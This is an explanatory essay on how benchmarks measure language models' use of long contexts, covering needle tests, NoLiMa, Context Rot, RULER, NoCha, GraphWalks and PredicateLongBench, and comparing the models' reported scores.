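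To explain why George Wilson shoots Gatsby, a reader has to combine passages from two chapters of *The Great Gatsby*. In the seventh chapter, Gatsby tells Carraway that Daisy was driving the car that killed Wilson's wife. In the last chapter, Tom admits that he told Wilson who owned the car. The reader also has to remember that Wilson doesn't know Daisy was driving.

In its announcement, Anthropic promised that Claude could answer questions of this kind, which need "synthesis" across many parts of a text. The Gatsby test did not examine that ability, because the model could have found the altered line without connecting it to any other. A question about Wilson's motive would not have been a good test either, because many study guides explain it.

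This argument shows only that a model could pass needle tests and fail at harder tasks. Several experiments since 2024 have tested whether real models do this.

### Questions that share words with the answer

Kamradt's question and needle both contained the words "thing to do in San Francisco". This overlap makes the search easy because a model can look for the question's words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all such overlap. One of its needles states that a character called Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been to the city.

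"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 models that accepted at least 128,000 tokens. In texts of 32,000 tokens, 11 of the models scored less than half of what they scored in very short texts. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, and it still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Questions that repeated the wording of the hidden sentence were much easier at the same lengths.

Chroma correctly objected that about 72% of these questions require outside knowledge, so the test measures two things at once. But GPT-4o had that knowledge, since its score was nearly perfect on short texts, and it failed to apply it when there was more text to search.

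In *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report from Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote eight needles (sentences to hide in a long text) for each of two questions. They compared vectors to measure how close each needle was in meaning to its question. Across 18 models, accuracy fell faster as the text grew longer when the needle was less similar to the question. In short texts, the better models could answer from even the least similar needles.

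### Longer texts and misleading passages

In the *Great Gatsby* test, the line about a software engineer was unlike any other in the book. Real documents often contain several passages that nearly answer a question. To imitate this, Hong and colleagues asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. They then added similar sentences that gave wrong answers, such as one about a college professor who advised writing every day.

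One misleading sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The effect was larger in longer texts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer, much as Claude 2.1 had in 2023. OpenAI's models more often gave confident wrong answers.

Another experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts. When asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

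This is evidence against filling a context window just because there is room. It doesn't show whether the models failed to find the facts or failed to reason about them, since the full history required both. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models can do worse with longer contexts even when they find the facts.

Chroma's simplest experiment had the models copy out a long run of one word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. All of them got worse as the run grew from 25 words to 10,000. Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the odd word without being asked, which is like a small version of the Gatsby test, but then didn't do the simple copying task. Because the copy had to be as long as the original, the experiment tests writing long text as much as reading it.

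Chroma has a stake in these results, since its vector database is more useful if long prompts work badly. It published its code, so other people can check the results.

### Short needles

In *Lost in the Haystack* (2025), Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues asked whether the length of the needle matters. For questions in biomedicine, mathematics and general knowledge, they prepared three versions of the passage containing the answer. The shortest contained little more than the answer, and the longer ones added supporting material. They hid each version among roughly 20,000 tokens of related text that did not contain the answer.

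All seven models did better with longer needles. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% with the short needle, 62% with the medium one and 73% with the long one. It scored 96% when given the short needle with no other text. The needle's position also mattered more when the needle was short. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% when the short needle came first to 33% when it was near the end. With the long needle, it fell from 84% to 65%.

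Needle length may not be the real cause. In the biomedical example the researchers printed, the short needle contains the genetic marker named in the question once, while the longer versions repeat it, so they match the question's wording more often as well as being longer. The researchers also noted that a longer needle makes up a larger share of the whole text.

### Linked facts and effective context length

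*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond retrieval with 13 tasks. In one, statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered through irrelevant text, and the model has to list every variable equal to 12345. No single statement gives the value of X3, so the model has to follow the chain. In another, the model has to find the most common words in a long list, which requires taking account of the whole list.

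The researchers defined each model's effective context length as the longest input at which its average score exceeded 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models they tested accepted at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten met this standard at that length. GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens but had an effective length of 64,000. LWM, an open model, accepted a million tokens but did not meet the standard even at 4,000.

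Those models are now outdated, but the distinction between accepted and effective length is still useful. The exact figures depend heavily on the standard. One version of Llama 3 scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, so its effective length was 16,000, but a score 0.3 points higher would have doubled it. The task matters even more. In a test by Modarressi and colleagues, which required models to keep 85% of their own score in short texts, GPT-4o had an effective length of only 8,000 tokens. An effective length is therefore of little use to customers unless the company names the test.

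### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, the closest controlled successor to the Gatsby test. NoCha uses 67 books, nearly all of them novels published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of almost identical claims about them, with one claim in each pair true and the other containing a false detail. The model receives the whole book and one claim, and has to decide whether the claim is true.

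Like Anthropic's staff, these readers changed one detail and gave a model the whole novel to find the error, but they changed a claim about the book rather than its text. This removes most of the shortcuts. The false detail fits the story, so the model can't find it by looking for words from the wrong century, and the books were too new for most models to have memorised. Each false claim is also paired with a true one, which provides the control that Anthropic's test lacked. A model scores a point only if it judges both claims correctly, so one that finds fault with everything scores nothing.

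The researchers had a good reason to avoid famous books. An earlier benchmark had tried to prevent memorisation by changing the names of important characters and places in well-known novels. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo only excerpts from these altered novels, it recognised the originals and identified the changes, so a model can pass this kind of test from memory.

GPT-4o did best on NoCha, getting 55.8% of pairs correct, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude 3 Opus, which had found 99.4% of the needles in Anthropic's test, got 49.4%. GPT-4 Turbo got 40.2%, although an earlier version had scored 100% on a standard needle test at 128,000 tokens. These results are the best evidence that models in 2024 were better at retrieving a sentence from a long text than at understanding the text.

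Scoring by pairs makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. GPT-4o judged about 77% of individual claims correctly. In a comparable check, other readers of the same books judged 97.4% of 152 claims correctly.

The researchers also sorted 121 of the pairs by how much of the book a reader needs to check them. Averaged across the models, accuracy was 59.8% for pairs that needed one or two sentences, 47.6% for those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% for those that needed the whole book. The first figure is rough because it comes from only about 15 pairs, but it is far below the scores on needle tests. This suggests that even finding a sentence is harder when it is part of the story.

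A correct answer did not always mean the model had understood the text. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read themselves. Claude 3 Opus gave a faulty explanation for 16.9% of the claims it had judged correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo for 45%.

Length was part of the difficulty. Claude 3 Opus's score on claims about short stories fell by up to 44.5 percentage points when it received a whole collection instead of only the relevant story. But all the models also made many mistakes with the single story, so they had some trouble reading fiction regardless of length.

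NoCha also tests Anthropic's claim that a large window would beat search on complex questions. The researchers used a keyword search to pick 50 excerpts from each book, about 17% of the text on average, and gave GPT-4o only those. On the pairs that all the main models attempted, it scored 51.0% with the excerpts and 58.2% with the full book, a gain of only seven points from about six times as much text. With the excerpts, GPT-4o did best on claims that one or two sentences could settle, scoring 73.3%.

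### What needle tests are still good for

NoCha cost $3,330 to write and about $8,000 to run on the commercial models. The researchers can't publish most of it because the books are under copyright, and they have to keep adding new books as models train on the old ones. A needle test costs almost nothing to write. A program can generate thousands of examples of any length, and another can mark them by checking each answer for the right word.

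The tester also controls where the needle goes, which is nearly impossible with a question about a whole plot. This control let Bianchi and colleagues discover Gemini's 61-point drop, which an average score over all depths would have hidden. Chroma found no notable effect of depth in its needle test, so a buyer can't assume that a weakness in one model or task will appear in another.

A needle test is a fair minimum requirement, because a model that can't find one fact on request won't reliably combine five. The exception is a model like Claude 2.1, which often failed because it was reluctant to answer, so a tester should read some of the wrong answers before concluding that the model can't find the fact.

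Retrieval also remains unsolved once the easy clues are gone. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the NOLIMA test to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the needle as well as answer the question, which guards against lucky guesses. The paper attributes failures more to finding the evidence than to understanding it. That conclusion is compatible with the case against simple needle tests, which make the evidence too easy to find.

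Hsieh and colleagues called their own artificial tasks convenient checks. They acknowledged that they had not shown that the scores predict performance on realistic work, and they recommended preferring more realistic tests such as NoCha.

### Harder tests for current models

Two newer tests are still artificial but harder than finding one odd sentence. One of them, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), gives the model a long conversation in which a user makes many similar requests, such as several for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem. Because the replies are similar, the model has to keep track of their order.

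In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a large network whose points have meaningless names. In one version, the model must do a breadth-first search, following the links outward step by step from a given point to find which points it reaches. In another, it must name the "parents" of a point, meaning every point that links directly to it.

Agentpedia gives GraphWalks results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the parents task at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5.

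At a million tokens, even a very strong model did worse when it had to link facts than when it had to find separate ones. It scored 18 points lower on breadth-first search, where each step depends on the one before, than on finding a point's parents. A model can find the parents by searching for lines that contain the point's name, which is retrieval with lexical overlap.

The drop between 256,000 and a million tokens is harder to interpret because, as Hong and colleagues pointed out, a longer GraphWalks prompt also contains a larger network, which makes the task more complicated.

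Anthropic has upgraded these models twice since June. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the latest version, released in November, first of 74 models. That ranking measures general ability, so it doesn't show how well the model uses a full context window.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) tried to separate length from other sources of difficulty. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one place where five in a row were in alphabetical order. They then added eight decoys, each in order except for one swapped pair, either scattered through the list or placed next to the right answer. They also ran the tasks on the words of real documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the models' reasoning set to high.

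| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, clustered decoys | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Random strings, find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, clustered decoys | 93 | 68 | 56 |

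Opus's score fell from 97% to 1% when eight decoys were scattered through a list of the same length. When the researchers moved the decoys next to the answer, its score recovered completely. They suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted words stands out and shows the model where to look. If so, the clustered version is easy for the same reason that the line about a software engineer is easy to find in *The Great Gatsby*, which is that it stands out from the surrounding text.

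The collapse looks less general in the lower half of the table. In real documents, scattered decoys lowered Opus's score by 12 points and didn't change GPT-5.4's, while Gemini did slightly better with them. Real documents already contain some nearly sorted runs of words, so adding eight more may not have changed much.

The models also failed mainly because they ran out of tokens, since the researchers let them write at most 16,000, including their reasoning. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the simplest random-string task rose from 62% to 92%. But it fell to 10% when the researchers used shorter strings, which fit 60,000 of them into a text with the same number of tokens. The number of places to check can therefore matter more than the length of the text.

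A few lines of code would solve all these word puzzles, and a model that can run programs could write that code. Models can also keep notes instead of relying on the context window alone. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 used its own notes to improve its work on tasks millions of tokens long. A program can't easily check a claim about a novel's plot, but notes taken chapter by chapter might help.
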